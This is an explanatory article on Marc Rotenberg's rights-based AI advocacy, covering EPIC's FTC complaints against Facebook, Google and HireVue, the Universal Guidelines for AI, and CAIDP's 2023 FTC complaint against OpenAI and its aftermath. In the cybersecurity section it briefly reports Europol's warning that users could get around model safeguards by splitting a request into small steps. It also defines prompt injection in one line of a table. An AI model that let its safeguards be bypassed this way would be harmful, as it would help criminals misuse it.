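# Marc Rotenberg's rights-based AI advocacy and the FTC complaint against OpenAI

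## From privacy law to artificial intelligence, 1994 to 2020

Marc Rotenberg is a US privacy lawyer who argues that governments should regulate artificial intelligence through enforceable law grounded in human rights. In 1994 he co-founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and litigation group, which he led before founding the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) in 2020. He became widely known in AI policy in March 2023, when CAIDP asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models, which were already in wide use. Congress had passed no law on such systems, and CAIDP based its request on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

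Rotenberg studied law at Stanford, then worked on law and technology as counsel to Senator Patrick Leahy on the Senate Judiciary Committee. He has taught privacy law at Georgetown since 1990 and has testified before Congress more than 60 times, according to the American Law Institute's *Marc Rotenberg*. Georgetown Law gives his current title as founder and president of CAIDP, while TU Wien's *Marc Rotenberg* gives it as "Executive Director and Founder".

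### How a complaint to the FTC works

Anyone can ask the FTC to act against a company by sending a signed statement of the alleged violation and any evidence they have, under the agency's procedural rules, *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024). The filer does not become a party to any resulting case, and these rules do not require the agency to reply. The FTC also keeps its investigations non-public and will not discuss complaints about particular companies, so an advocacy group may file and publicise a complaint but hear nothing more about it.

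The usual legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices. The FTC (2025) defines a deceptive practice as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

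If the FTC takes up a complaint, its commissioners can pass a resolution that allows them to send the company a civil investigative demand, a compulsory order to hand over documents and answer questions. The demand is not a finding of wrongdoing. Once the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can bring a case before an administrative judge or in federal court. The company can settle by signing a consent order, accepting binding requirements without admitting liability. The public then normally has thirty days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final. A company that later breaks a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, so any payment often comes years after the original complaint.

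### Facebook and Google Buzz

EPIC and nine other groups complained to the FTC about Facebook on 17 December 2009, after the company changed its settings and exposed information that users might have marked as private, such as lists of friends. Rotenberg said in a statement in eWeek's *Facebook Privacy Complaints Spur Call for FTC Investigation* that Facebook should not be able to "turn down the privacy dial on so many American consumers". The groups wanted the FTC to make Facebook restore the old settings. The head of the agency's consumer protection bureau replied that the complaint raised issues "of particular interest", according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Expresses Interest in Facebook’s Privacy Practices*.

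Facebook settled almost two years later, on 29 November 2011. It agreed to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy choices, to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to undergo independent audits every two years for twenty years. The settlement did not restore the old settings. The FTC told one commenter that restoring them could confuse users because the site had changed so much since 2009. EPIC asked for stronger terms, but the commissioners made the order final, unchanged, on 10 August 2012.

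According to EPIC's own chronology, *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, the FTC then brought no charge under the order for six years, despite numerous complaints. It opened an investigation in March 2018, after news that the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the records of 87 million users. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a record $5 billion for violating the 2012 order, and the FTC (2019) said new restrictions and a modified corporate structure would hold the company accountable. EPIC saw no meaningful change to Facebook's business practices in the deal and asked the court to let it intervene.

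The Google case moved faster. On 9 February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, and filled each user's contact list with the people they emailed most. The lists were public by default. EPIC filed its complaint seven days later, according to its *In re Google Buzz*. In March 2011 Google accepted a consent order that carried no fine but required twenty years of independent audits and, for the first time in any FTC settlement, a comprehensive privacy programme. The FTC acknowledged EPIC's complaint when it announced the settlement. The commissioners finalised the order that October without any of the changes commenters had requested, as EPIC noted in *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011).

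In February 2012 EPIC sued the FTC in federal court to make it enforce the Buzz order against Google's plan to merge each user's data from all its services into a single profile (InfoLawGroup, *EPIC Alleges Epic FTC Fail In Google Saga; We Review the Complaint*, 2012). The judge dismissed the suit, holding that the decision to enforce belonged to the agency. EPIC could start a process that led to a binding order, but it could not control the order's terms or enforcement. That August Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over a different breach of the same order, which involved tracking users of Apple's Safari browser.

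### HireVue and the AI job interview

EPIC later filed similar complaints against companies that score people by algorithm. CAIDP (2023) lists two under Rotenberg's name, one in 2017 about Universal Tennis, which rates tennis players, and one on 6 November 2019 about HireVue, a Utah recruiting company.

HireVue sold employers software for screening applicants. Candidates answered a fixed set of questions on webcam, and the software converted each recording into thousands of data points about the candidate's words, voice and face. A model built from data on the employer's top performers then estimated qualities such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence". Only employers saw the results. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company attributed 10% to 30% of a candidate's score to facial expressions.

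The deception charge depended on the definition of facial recognition. HireVue told candidates that it did not use facial recognition or track facial features "for identity recognition purposes". EPIC argued in its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) that the FTC's own definition covers software that analyses a face to predict emotion, whether or not it identifies anyone. HireVue's qualifier about identity recognition gave the company a plausible defence, and EPIC left those words out when it quoted the statement in its web summary of the case.

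EPIC applied the three-part test for unfairness. It argued that candidates lost job opportunities and control over their biometric data. They could not avoid this, because hundreds of large employers used HireVue and gave applicants no way to opt out or mount a meaningful challenge. Employers also had other, long-established ways to assess people. EPIC warned that the software might mark down applicants with conditions such as autism or Parkinson's disease, as LexBlog noted. But EPIC overestimated how widely the assessments were used. It wrote that 700 companies relied on them, which was roughly HireVue's whole customer base. The Washington Post's *Rights group files federal complaint against AI-hiring firm HireVue* (2019) reported that more than 100 had used the AI scoring. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, later told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm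 audit*, that about 20% of customers chose it.

EPIC further argued that HireVue had violated the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI, two sets of standards that Rotenberg had helped to write. Neither is binding on companies, so EPIC relied on a subsection of the FTC Act that lets the agency consider "established public policies" when it judges unfairness, and pointed out that the United States had endorsed the OECD Principles. The same subsection bars the agency from using public policy as the primary basis for a finding of unfairness, so EPIC still had to show injury.

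EPIC wanted the FTC to investigate HireVue, halt its scoring of candidates and make it publish its algorithms. Bloomberg Law reported that an FTC spokeswoman confirmed the agency had received the complaint but declined further comment.

HireVue dropped facial analysis without any public FTC action. It announced the change in January 2021, but SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates it to March 2020, four months after the complaint. In *Industry leadership* (2021), Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, said it made the change because language analysis had improved so much that visual data added little. She told Kahn that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker conceded in Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) that public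 outcry had also played a part. EPIC can claim some of the credit because its complaint fed that outcry, but so did press coverage, and Illinois had just passed a law on AI video interviews.

HireVue continued to analyse speech and intonation, which EPIC (2021) thought carried similar risks of discrimination. Merve Hickok, later CAIDP's chair, told SHRM that the assumed link between a candidate's intonation or word choice and success at work was also flawed. HireVue did not publish its algorithms, and Parker said outsiders would learn little from thousands of models customised for different employers. The company released an outside audit that was favourable on bias, but ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covered only pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires, and The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reported wide criticism of how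 HireVue used the audit.

### The rights-based approach

The HireVue complaint rested on a claim that Rotenberg had been making for years. At an OECD forum in Tokyo in 2014, he urged democratic countries to establish "algorithmic transparency". A year later in Paris, he told a UNESCO audience that "knowledge of the algorithm is a fundamental right, a human right", a remark recorded in CAIDP's *Commentaries*. On this view, when a company's software decides who gets a job or a loan, the people affected have a right to an explanation, and the company cannot choose to withhold it.

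He helped turn the idea into a fuller code. The Public Voice, a civil society forum, launched the Universal Guidelines for AI in Brussels on 23 October 2018, with endorsements from more than 150 experts and 40 organisations. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains twelve provisions:

1. Transparency: people have a right to know the basis of an AI decision about them, including its factors and logic.
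2. Human determination: people have a right to a final decision by a person.
3. Identification: the public must know which institution is responsible for a system.
4. Fairness: institutions must keep unfair bias and impermissible discrimination out of their systems.
5. Assessment and accountability: institutions should evaluate a system's purpose, benefits and risks before deploying it, and must answer for its decisions.
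6. Accuracy, reliability and validity: institutions must ensure all three.
7. Data quality: institutions must establish where their data came from and whether it is relevant.
8. Public safety: institutions must assess and control the risks of systems that direct physical devices.
9. Cybersecurity: institutions must secure their systems against attack.
10. Secret profiling: no institution may run a secret profiling system.
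11. Unitary scoring: no national government may give its citizens or residents a general-purpose score.
12. Termination: an institution must shut down a system if human control of it is no longer possible.

The assessment required before deployment is meant to determine whether a system should exist. In an explanatory memorandum, The Public Voice wrote that a project should not go forward if the assessment reveals substantial risks, and that assessment should continue while the system is in use. It called the duty to terminate "the ultimate statement of accountability". An earlier draft, published by the Michael Dukakis Institute, applied this duty when an institution "will lose control of the system". The final wording applies only when control is no longer possible, and by then the institution may be least able to shut the system down.

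Rotenberg also served on the expert group that helped draft the OECD AI Principles, which the organisation's members adopted in 2019. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. They are accompanied by five recommendations to governments on research, infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. The Principles are non-binding and weaker than the Guidelines. They treat human determination as one possible safeguard, "appropriate to the context", while the Guidelines make it a right, and the 2019 text had no duty to terminate. But governments had signed the Principles, so EPIC could present them to the FTC as public policy.

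The Guidelines are also voluntary, like the many ethics codes that companies have written for themselves. But EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* reports that Rotenberg hoped at the launch to see them adopted in law, which would give people a remedy that a company could not withdraw. David Kaye, then a United Nations rapporteur, made a similar distinction in 2018. He wrote, in a passage quoted by the Global Campus of Human Rights, that human rights law provides the fundamental rules and that ethics frameworks may help to apply them.

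Technical alignment is another separate field, in which researchers try to make AI models pursue the goals that people intend. Rotenberg's 2024 chapter "Human Rights Alignment" uses the word for governance, to mean that the rules for AI match fundamental rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. A system could be aligned in one sense but not the other. For example, a hiring model might do exactly what an employer intends while rejected applicants get no explanation and no way to appeal.

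Broad rights give engineers little guidance on what to build. "Fairness", for example, does not specify which error rates to equalise or between which groups. Google researchers raised a version of this problem in *Can AI Agents Be Aligned With Human Rights* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), asking how developers can embed human rights in training. They wrote that much current work examines systems only after release, so it does little to guide an AI agent in an unfamiliar situation.

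Rotenberg's texts concede part of the point. The memorandum says that there is "no simple answer" to what counts as unfair and that the judgement often depends on context. In the 2024 chapter, he grants that legal language is imprecise, but also warns that promoters of a technology may claim that established rights must change to make room for it. He puts the duties on institutions, which must assess a system, identify themselves, explain decisions and accept human review. An institution can do this without a mathematical definition of fairness, but someone must still decide what counts as an "adequate" evaluation. HireVue's narrow audit suggests how much can depend on that decision.

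By 2020 governments had AI principles that Rotenberg could hold them to. That year he founded CAIDP to train people in AI policy and advise governments and international organisations. In November he published "Time to Assess National AI Policies" in *Communications of the ACM*, and CAIDP took on that assessment with an annual rating of countries, the CAIDP Index.

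## The March 2023 complaint against OpenAI and the pause letter

Rotenberg and Merve Hickok were calling for US regulation of AI before OpenAI released GPT-4. On 6 March 2023 the New York Times published their letter "Regulating A.I.: The U.S. Needs to Act", and that month Hickok told a House committee that the country lacked the laws and the government expertise to manage the technology. In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. The company also published a technical report and a "system card" describing the model's risks and its efforts to reduce them.

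On 20 March Hickok and Rotenberg announced that CAIDP would file a complaint with the FTC that week. They wanted the agency to "hit the pause button" on new commercial versions of GPT until safeguards existed, to give laws and institutions time to catch up. CAIDP invited the public to send in evidence, but warned that it could not use general policy arguments or unsupported claims. It also expected others to join the complaint, but only Rotenberg, Hickok and four CAIDP researchers had signed it when CAIDP filed on 30 March.

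The pause letter had made the news the day before. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. Rotenberg was among the first 25 names listed. CAIDP cited the letter in its complaint, but Meyer (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* that CAIDP had planned the filing before the letter came out.

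### The argument under Section 5

In CAIDP's 46-page complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), Rotenberg and his colleagues asked the FTC to find that the commercial release of GPT-4 violated Section 5 of the FTC Act. They invoked both of the section's tests, deception and unfairness, and added that a company also deceives if it makes claims without a "reasonable basis."

The argument has five premises:

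1. GPT-4 is a commercial product. OpenAI listed it under "products" and published prices for it, so the FTC has jurisdiction.
2. OpenAI knew about the dangers. Its system card covered disinformation, weapons proliferation and cybersecurity, and described the company's own safety measures as "limited" and "brittle".
3. Nobody independent assessed the model before its release.
4. The FTC had already told companies what it expected. In 2020 it wrote that AI tools should be "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound" and should foster accountability. In 2021 it advised companies to test algorithms for discrimination before using them and suggested independent audits.
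5. Disclaimers do not cure known dangers. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited dozens of activities and made businesses that used its models in medicine, finance or law show consumers a disclaimer. CAIDP called it "unconscionable" to sell a product with so many known risks and disclaim responsibility for them.

OpenAI's own documents are good evidence that it knew about the risks. CAIDP cited no source for its opening claim that there had been no independent assessment. The FTC guidance consisted largely of blog posts and reports, which are not binding, so a company that ignores it has not necessarily broken the law. On disclaimers, CAIDP quoted an FTC post from that March that called warnings to customers about misuse "hardly sufficient to deter bad actors". The quote supports the point about fraudsters who use GPT-4, but it does not settle what OpenAI owes an honest user who gets a wrong answer.

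### The alleged harms

CAIDP's main evidence of bias was OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups". CAIDP also quoted "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that models trained on large, uncurated web data absorb views that harm marginalised people, and that the harm is hard to trace when developers do not document the data. CAIDP did not identify anyone who had lost a job or a loan because of GPT-4.

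The evidence on children came from a letter by Senator Michael Bennet, which described how Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, had advised researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. But My AI was another company's product, and CAIDP did not establish which model it ran on. CAIDP's direct criticism of OpenAI was that the system card gave no details of any checks or measures to protect children.

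CAIDP had evidence of actual misuse in cybersecurity. The security company Check Point had found criminals using OpenAI's tools to write malicious software within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, some of them with little or no coding experience. Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that users could easily get around the safeguards by breaking a request into small steps. Check Point's report predated GPT-4, but OpenAI wrote that the new model continued a trend of potentially lowering the cost of some steps in an attack.

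CAIDP collected OpenAI's statements about false output in the complaint's section on deception. The company wrote that GPT-4 "maintains a tendency to make up facts", often more convincingly than earlier models. It also warned that errors could become more dangerous as a model became more truthful, because users would learn to trust it.

The clearest injury to existing users came in March 2023, when ChatGPT showed some people's chat histories to others and OpenAI had to suspend the chat history feature. CAIDP's argument about European data protection law was weaker. Because OpenAI's data processing form for business customers excluded ChatGPT, CAIDP inferred that the company appeared to have no legal authority to process Europeans' data. But that law allows several legal bases for processing, and the FTC does not enforce it.

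CAIDP objected that OpenAI had withheld the model's size, training data and training methods. The AI researcher Kate Crawford had written that outsiders could not test such a system or predict its harms without this information. The law firm O'Melveny's memo *Advocacy Group Files Complaint Urging FTC to Halt GPT-4* (2023) noted that CAIDP quoted extensively from two OpenAI reports while faulting the company's transparency. Quoting the reports was consistent with that criticism, since OpenAI had disclosed many risks but not how it built the model.

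The complaint's public safety evidence included a forecast that OpenAI had commissioned from experts because it worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race among developers and lower safety standards. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce this acceleration. CAIDP stressed that OpenAI had acknowledged the risk and released the model anyway. It also cited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, but conceded that existential risk fell outside the FTC's legal authority.

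A separate section on consumer protection relied on hypothetical questions from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, such as what would happen if ChatGPT gave people bad advice on debt. CAIDP also quoted BEUC's deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, who sat on CAIDP's board. CAIDP identified her as a board member in its press release (CAIDP, 2023) but not in the complaint.

### What CAIDP asked the FTC to do

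Besides an investigation and a finding that OpenAI had broken the law, CAIDP asked the FTC to:

1. halt further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI;
2. require independent assessment of GPT products before future deployment;
3. require compliance with the FTC's AI guidance before further deployment;
4. require independent assessment throughout the GPT life cycle;
5. set up a public system for reporting GPT-4 incidents, similar to the FTC's system for reporting consumer fraud;
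6. begin a rulemaking on baseline standards for generative AI products;
7. provide any other relief it found necessary and appropriate.

The first request is narrower than a ban, because the word "further" leaves existing services alone. Its scope is unclear, though, because CAIDP asked in the complaint's summary only for a halt to further releases of GPT-4, while the list of requests covers "GPT", which CAIDP defined as the whole family of models. According to the CAIDP press release, the suspension would last until OpenAI complied with the FTC's guidance, but terms such as "fair" and "explainable" do not set a measurable standard.

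O'Melveny doubted that the FTC had the authority to grant everything on the list and thought a pause was unlikely in the near future. The agency could investigate OpenAI, or use its separate power to order companies to submit reports for a general study of generative AI. It could seek an injunction, but would probably have to investigate first. A rulemaking would also take a long time, because the FTC must accept written comments and offer an informal hearing.

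### Weak points in the legal case

The deception claim depends on treating a model's false answer as a misleading act by the company. CAIDP took its definition of deception from an AI ethics paper in which researchers at the AI company DeepMind suggested using the term when a model's prediction causes a false belief in a user. Under Section 5, the FTC would still need to attribute the answer to OpenAI, or decide that selling a system that produces convincing falsehoods is itself a deceptive practice.

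The idea of a deceptive product had some support. VentureBeat quoted FTC attorney Michael Atleson, who had written that the law can apply to a tool "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or sole purpose. But GPT-4 is a general-purpose system, and OpenAI had publicly warned that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Such warnings help CAIDP prove that OpenAI knew about the problem, but make it harder to prove that the company misled people about it. CAIDP could answer that few consumers read a system card.

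CAIDP gave one paragraph to a more conventional deception argument. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticised the exam results that OpenAI published for GPT-4, suggesting that the company might have tested the model on questions from its training data. If the scores were inflated, OpenAI would have exaggerated what its product could do, and Atleson had told VentureBeat that companies cannot do that. CAIDP would still have needed to show that the scores were wrong and that they mattered to consumers.

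CAIDP quoted the legal test for unfairness twice but never applied its three parts to GPT-4, although EPIC had applied them to HireVue. The first part requires substantial injury. The FTC can act on likely injury, so OpenAI's warnings count as evidence, but most of them described what the model could do rather than how often anyone would suffer harm.

A ChatGPT user can avoid the injury by checking an answer or no longer using the service, but someone who receives a phishing email written with GPT-4 has no such choice, and neither does someone whose personal information is in the training data. This would have been CAIDP's best argument that the injury was not avoidable, but the complaint did not spell it out. The complaint also did not weigh GPT-4's benefits, although Hickok acknowledged "the opportunities" in the press release. The FTC could hardly have skipped weighing those benefits against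 the harm, since the product was already in wide use.

CAIDP also argued from public policy, telling the FTC that the OECD AI Principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI were both "established public policies" and that the agency "is expected to consider" such policies when it judges unfairness. The statute, which the complaint quotes in footnote 143, provides only that the FTC "may" consider them, and not as "a primary basis" for its decision, so CAIDP still had to show injury, as EPIC had with HireVue. The Universal Guidelines, a civil society text, are also difficult to call established policy in the United States.

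OpenAI had not responded to Meyer when Fortune published his article. Meyer noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently argued that the company put safety limits on its models that rivals did not.

### How the pause letter differed

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists 31,810 signatures. Its signatories wanted laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They also called for new regulators and for liability for harm caused by AI, and cited the OECD AI Principles as a legal precedent for requiring safe systems. These demands overlap with Rotenberg's, but CAIDP sought a different measure from the pause.

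| | Pause letter | CAIDP complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | All AI laboratories | The FTC |
| Activity to stop | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Further commercial deployment of GPT by OpenAI |
| Duration | At least six months | Until safeguards are in place |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if laboratories do not act quickly | A binding order |

CAIDP blurred this difference. It told the FTC that the experts wanted to suspend "further deployment" of large language models and that this was "precisely the focus" of its complaint, but the passage it then quoted asked for a pause in training. OpenAI could have followed the letter and still sold GPT-4, or obeyed the order CAIDP wanted and still trained a successor. That order would not have affected OpenAI's competitors unless the FTC also made rules for the whole industry.

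A regulator's order has one legal advantage over a voluntary pause. O'Melveny noted that CAIDP had approvingly quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, on the need for a process that would let companies release models more slowly. The firm's lawyers wrote that if competitors arranged this among themselves, it would arguably be an agreement to reduce output, which competition policy opposes. A joint pause by laboratories could raise the same problem, whereas regulators might be able to justify the slowdown. The lawyers also cautioned that with any pause, the United States might lose its lead over rivals such as China.

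Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Meyer calls "pro-Big Tech", rejected the letter's premise. He wrote that "Skynet is not on the horizon", referring to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. In ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* (2023), he said that "fears about AI are out of control". He made these comments before CAIDP filed its complaint, so they do not address the complaint's evidence on privacy or cybercrime.

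The criticism from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors was more awkward for Rotenberg, because the Future of Life Institute had cited their paper and CAIDP had told the FTC that the call for a moratorium "follows from the earlier work" of Gebru. On 31 March, the day after the filing, the four authors published a statement against the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They were also "dismayed" at the number of computing professionals involved (reproduced in Axbom, 2023). They blamed present harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* gives their priorities for regulation as transparency, accountability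 and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell also said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. She thought the letter favoured the priorities of the institute's supporters, and Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

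Other groups made similar objections. Sarah Myers West, whom CAIDP had quoted in its complaint, said in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) backed the authors' statement and urged governments to regulate within a "rights-based framework", which is also Rotenberg's position.

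These objections apply much more to the letter than to the complaint. CAIDP had asked an existing agency to enforce an existing law, and most of its evidence concerned products already on sale. But Rotenberg had signed both documents and presented them to the FTC as the same request, which made it easier for critics to treat them as one campaign.

Rotenberg defended the letter in public. Fox News' *Elon Musk’s call to pause AI developments ‘exactly correct’* quotes his verdict on Musk's call in its headline, which he gave in a joint appearance with another signatory, Louis Rosenberg of Unanimous AI. He firmly supported a pause but did not necessarily share every fear in the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with it completely. His reasons are clearer in the announcement of 20 March, where he and Hickok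 warned of "catastrophic outcomes" if people lost control of AI systems, but also complained of secrecy, fabricated answers and the lack of independent assessment.

The letter did not slow the industry. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) reported in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had accelerated their adoption of AI.

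## What regulators did after the complaint, 2023 to 2026

The FTC did not reply to CAIDP's complaint. On 18 May 2023, seven weeks after the filing, CAIDP fellow Christabel Randolph asked the commissioners at an open meeting whether they had started an investigation. "To date, we have not even received an acknowledgement," she told them, according to CAIDP's web page on the case, *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023). She pointed out that the FTC had announced its Facebook investigation after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and asked for a similar response.

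On 10 July CAIDP filed a supplement that listed investigations and legal proceedings against OpenAI in other countries and added risks to democracy. CAIDP also reminded the FTC that its commissioners had promised to protect consumers from unregulated AI products. Rotenberg complained that other countries had taken "swift action" while the FTC had not acknowledged the first filing.

Three days later the Washington Post published a leaked civil investigative demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The agency had no comment. Altman wrote on Twitter that the leak would "not help build trust", but that OpenAI would work with the FTC and was "confident we follow the law" (Hamilton, 2023, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC*). According to ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, the leak was extraordinary for an agency that keeps its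 investigations non-public.

### What the FTC asked OpenAI

The demand contained 49 questions and requests for 17 classes of documents, according to Mintz's *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023). The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken Section 5 through its privacy and data security practices, or through practices that risked harming consumers, "including reputational harm".

CAIDP wrote that the demand "closely traces" the main concerns in its complaint and supplement. Summaries by Mintz, ArentFox Schiff and a third law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, allow a comparison with the complaint:

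| CAIDP's concern | What the FTC asked about | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| False output and inflated claims | Advertising, statements about accuracy, disclosures of limitations, and research on what consumers understood | Close |
| Privacy | The March 2023 chat history bug, personal information in training data, and requests to opt out or delete data | Close |
| Secrecy about how OpenAI built GPT-4 | Training data, its sources, and how OpenAI retrained and refined its models | Partial: OpenAI would answer the FTC, not the public |
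| No independent assessment before release | OpenAI's own procedures for assessing risk before release | Partial |
| Cybersecurity | Security incidents, plugins, and "prompt injection" attacks, which trick a model into ignoring its instructions | Partial: CAIDP's evidence was mainly about criminals using the tools |
| Bias, disinformation and weapons | Complaints to OpenAI about harms that its GPT-4 system card calls "safety challenges" | Indirect |
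| Children's safety | No separate request in the three summaries | None apparent |

The FTC also gave a lot of attention to false statements about real people, asking how OpenAI tested for them, how it handled reports of them, and whether its models treated public figures differently. CAIDP had complained about false output in general, but its summary of the complaint does not mention reputational harm. Saying that the FTC's demand "closely traces" the complaint is fair for privacy and deception, but too strong for the demand as a whole.

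### Whether the complaint led to the investigation

Much of the overlap between CAIDP's complaint and the FTC's questions could have arisen independently, because both drew on the same material. Both used the GPT-4 system card, and OpenAI had disclosed the chat history bug. ArentFox Schiff noted that the FTC had previewed its advertising questions in blog posts. CAIDP had based part of its complaint on the same guidance.

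The dates are also ambiguous evidence of CAIDP's influence. Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) reported on 13 July that the FTC had sent the 20-page demand that week. Rothwell Figg's *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* described the investigation as coming "on the heels of" CAIDP's supplement, but FTC staff are unlikely to have drafted 49 detailed questions in the few days after receiving it. The March complaint is a more plausible influence because it arrived more than three months earlier. But by July OpenAI also faced several new class actions over privacy and intellectual property, which Rothwell Figg mentioned.

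The FTC has not said in any public statement or released record that CAIDP's complaint prompted its investigation. The agency does sometimes acknowledge complaints, as it did with EPIC's when it announced the Google Buzz settlement in 2011. CAIDP asked for an investigation before the FTC was known to have opened one. The complaint may have contributed to the FTC's decision to investigate, but the evidence does not establish that it did.

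### What happened to the 2023 investigation

CAIDP sent the FTC a second supplement, dated 14 November 2023, with a letter to the agency's chair, Lina Khan. The 37-page document covered enforcement abroad, new problems with ChatGPT and commitments OpenAI had allegedly broken. CAIDP wanted the FTC to move the investigation forward and order safeguards. It also quoted President Biden's new executive order on AI, in which he promised to enforce existing consumer protection laws.

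No outcome of the investigation is public. The FTC may have closed it without announcing it. ArentFox Schiff noted that many investigations end without enforcement and that the agency only sometimes publishes a closing letter. In October 2024 EPIC, which Rotenberg no longer led, filed its own complaint, *In re OpenAI* (2024), asking the FTC to open an investigation of the company.

Requests under the Freedom of Information Act have not settled the question. Heeter (2023), in *OpenAI Security Practices*, asked for complaints and investigation reports about OpenAI. Wayne (2025), in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, requested the investigative file but described the matter as "anticompetitive practices", although the 2023 demand concerned consumer protection. The FTC acknowledged Wayne's request and later sent an update, but the posted correspondence does not include the file. FedScoop's *Responsive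 Complaints* (2025) contains consumers' complaints, including a subscriber's accusation that OpenAI misrepresented how it deleted data. These complaints do not show what the FTC's investigators concluded.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could lead it to disclose more about the investigation, since companies must describe significant legal risks to investors. But OpenAI submitted its registration statement confidentially in June 2026 (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), so the public learned nothing about the investigation from that filing.

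Federal policy had meanwhile turned against cases like this one. In January 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to prepare an AI action plan (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). The plan, published that July, called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration, to ensure that they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The OpenAI investigation was one of these, but the government has not published any decision about it.

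Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) reported that in December 2025 the FTC reopened and set aside a 2024 consent order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant. The agency had accused Rytr of giving customers a tool for generating fake reviews. A similar theory could apply to GPT-4 if OpenAI gave other people the means to commit fraud, so the reversal made that part of CAIDP's argument less likely to succeed at the FTC.

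### The Italian case

CAIDP's strongest foreign example was Italy, where the data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. CAIDP had filed its complaint only the day before, and the authority based its decision on European privacy law. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

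The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, had not notified the authority of the March 2023 breach, and had lacked proper age checks. These findings matched CAIDP's concerns about privacy and children more closely than anything the FTC had published. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

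Italy obtained a halt within days, while CAIDP was still asking the FTC for one in November, partly because European law, unlike Section 5, requires a company to have a legal basis before it processes personal data.

### Companion chatbots and the states

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies tested for harm to children before and after release, what they told parents, how they enforced age limits and how they used personal information from conversations.

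CAIDP's complaint had covered children's safety, testing before release, and Snap's chatbot. The FTC's interest in emotional relationships with chatbots and in how companies profit from keeping users engaged was new. The FTC's announcement did not mention CAIDP.

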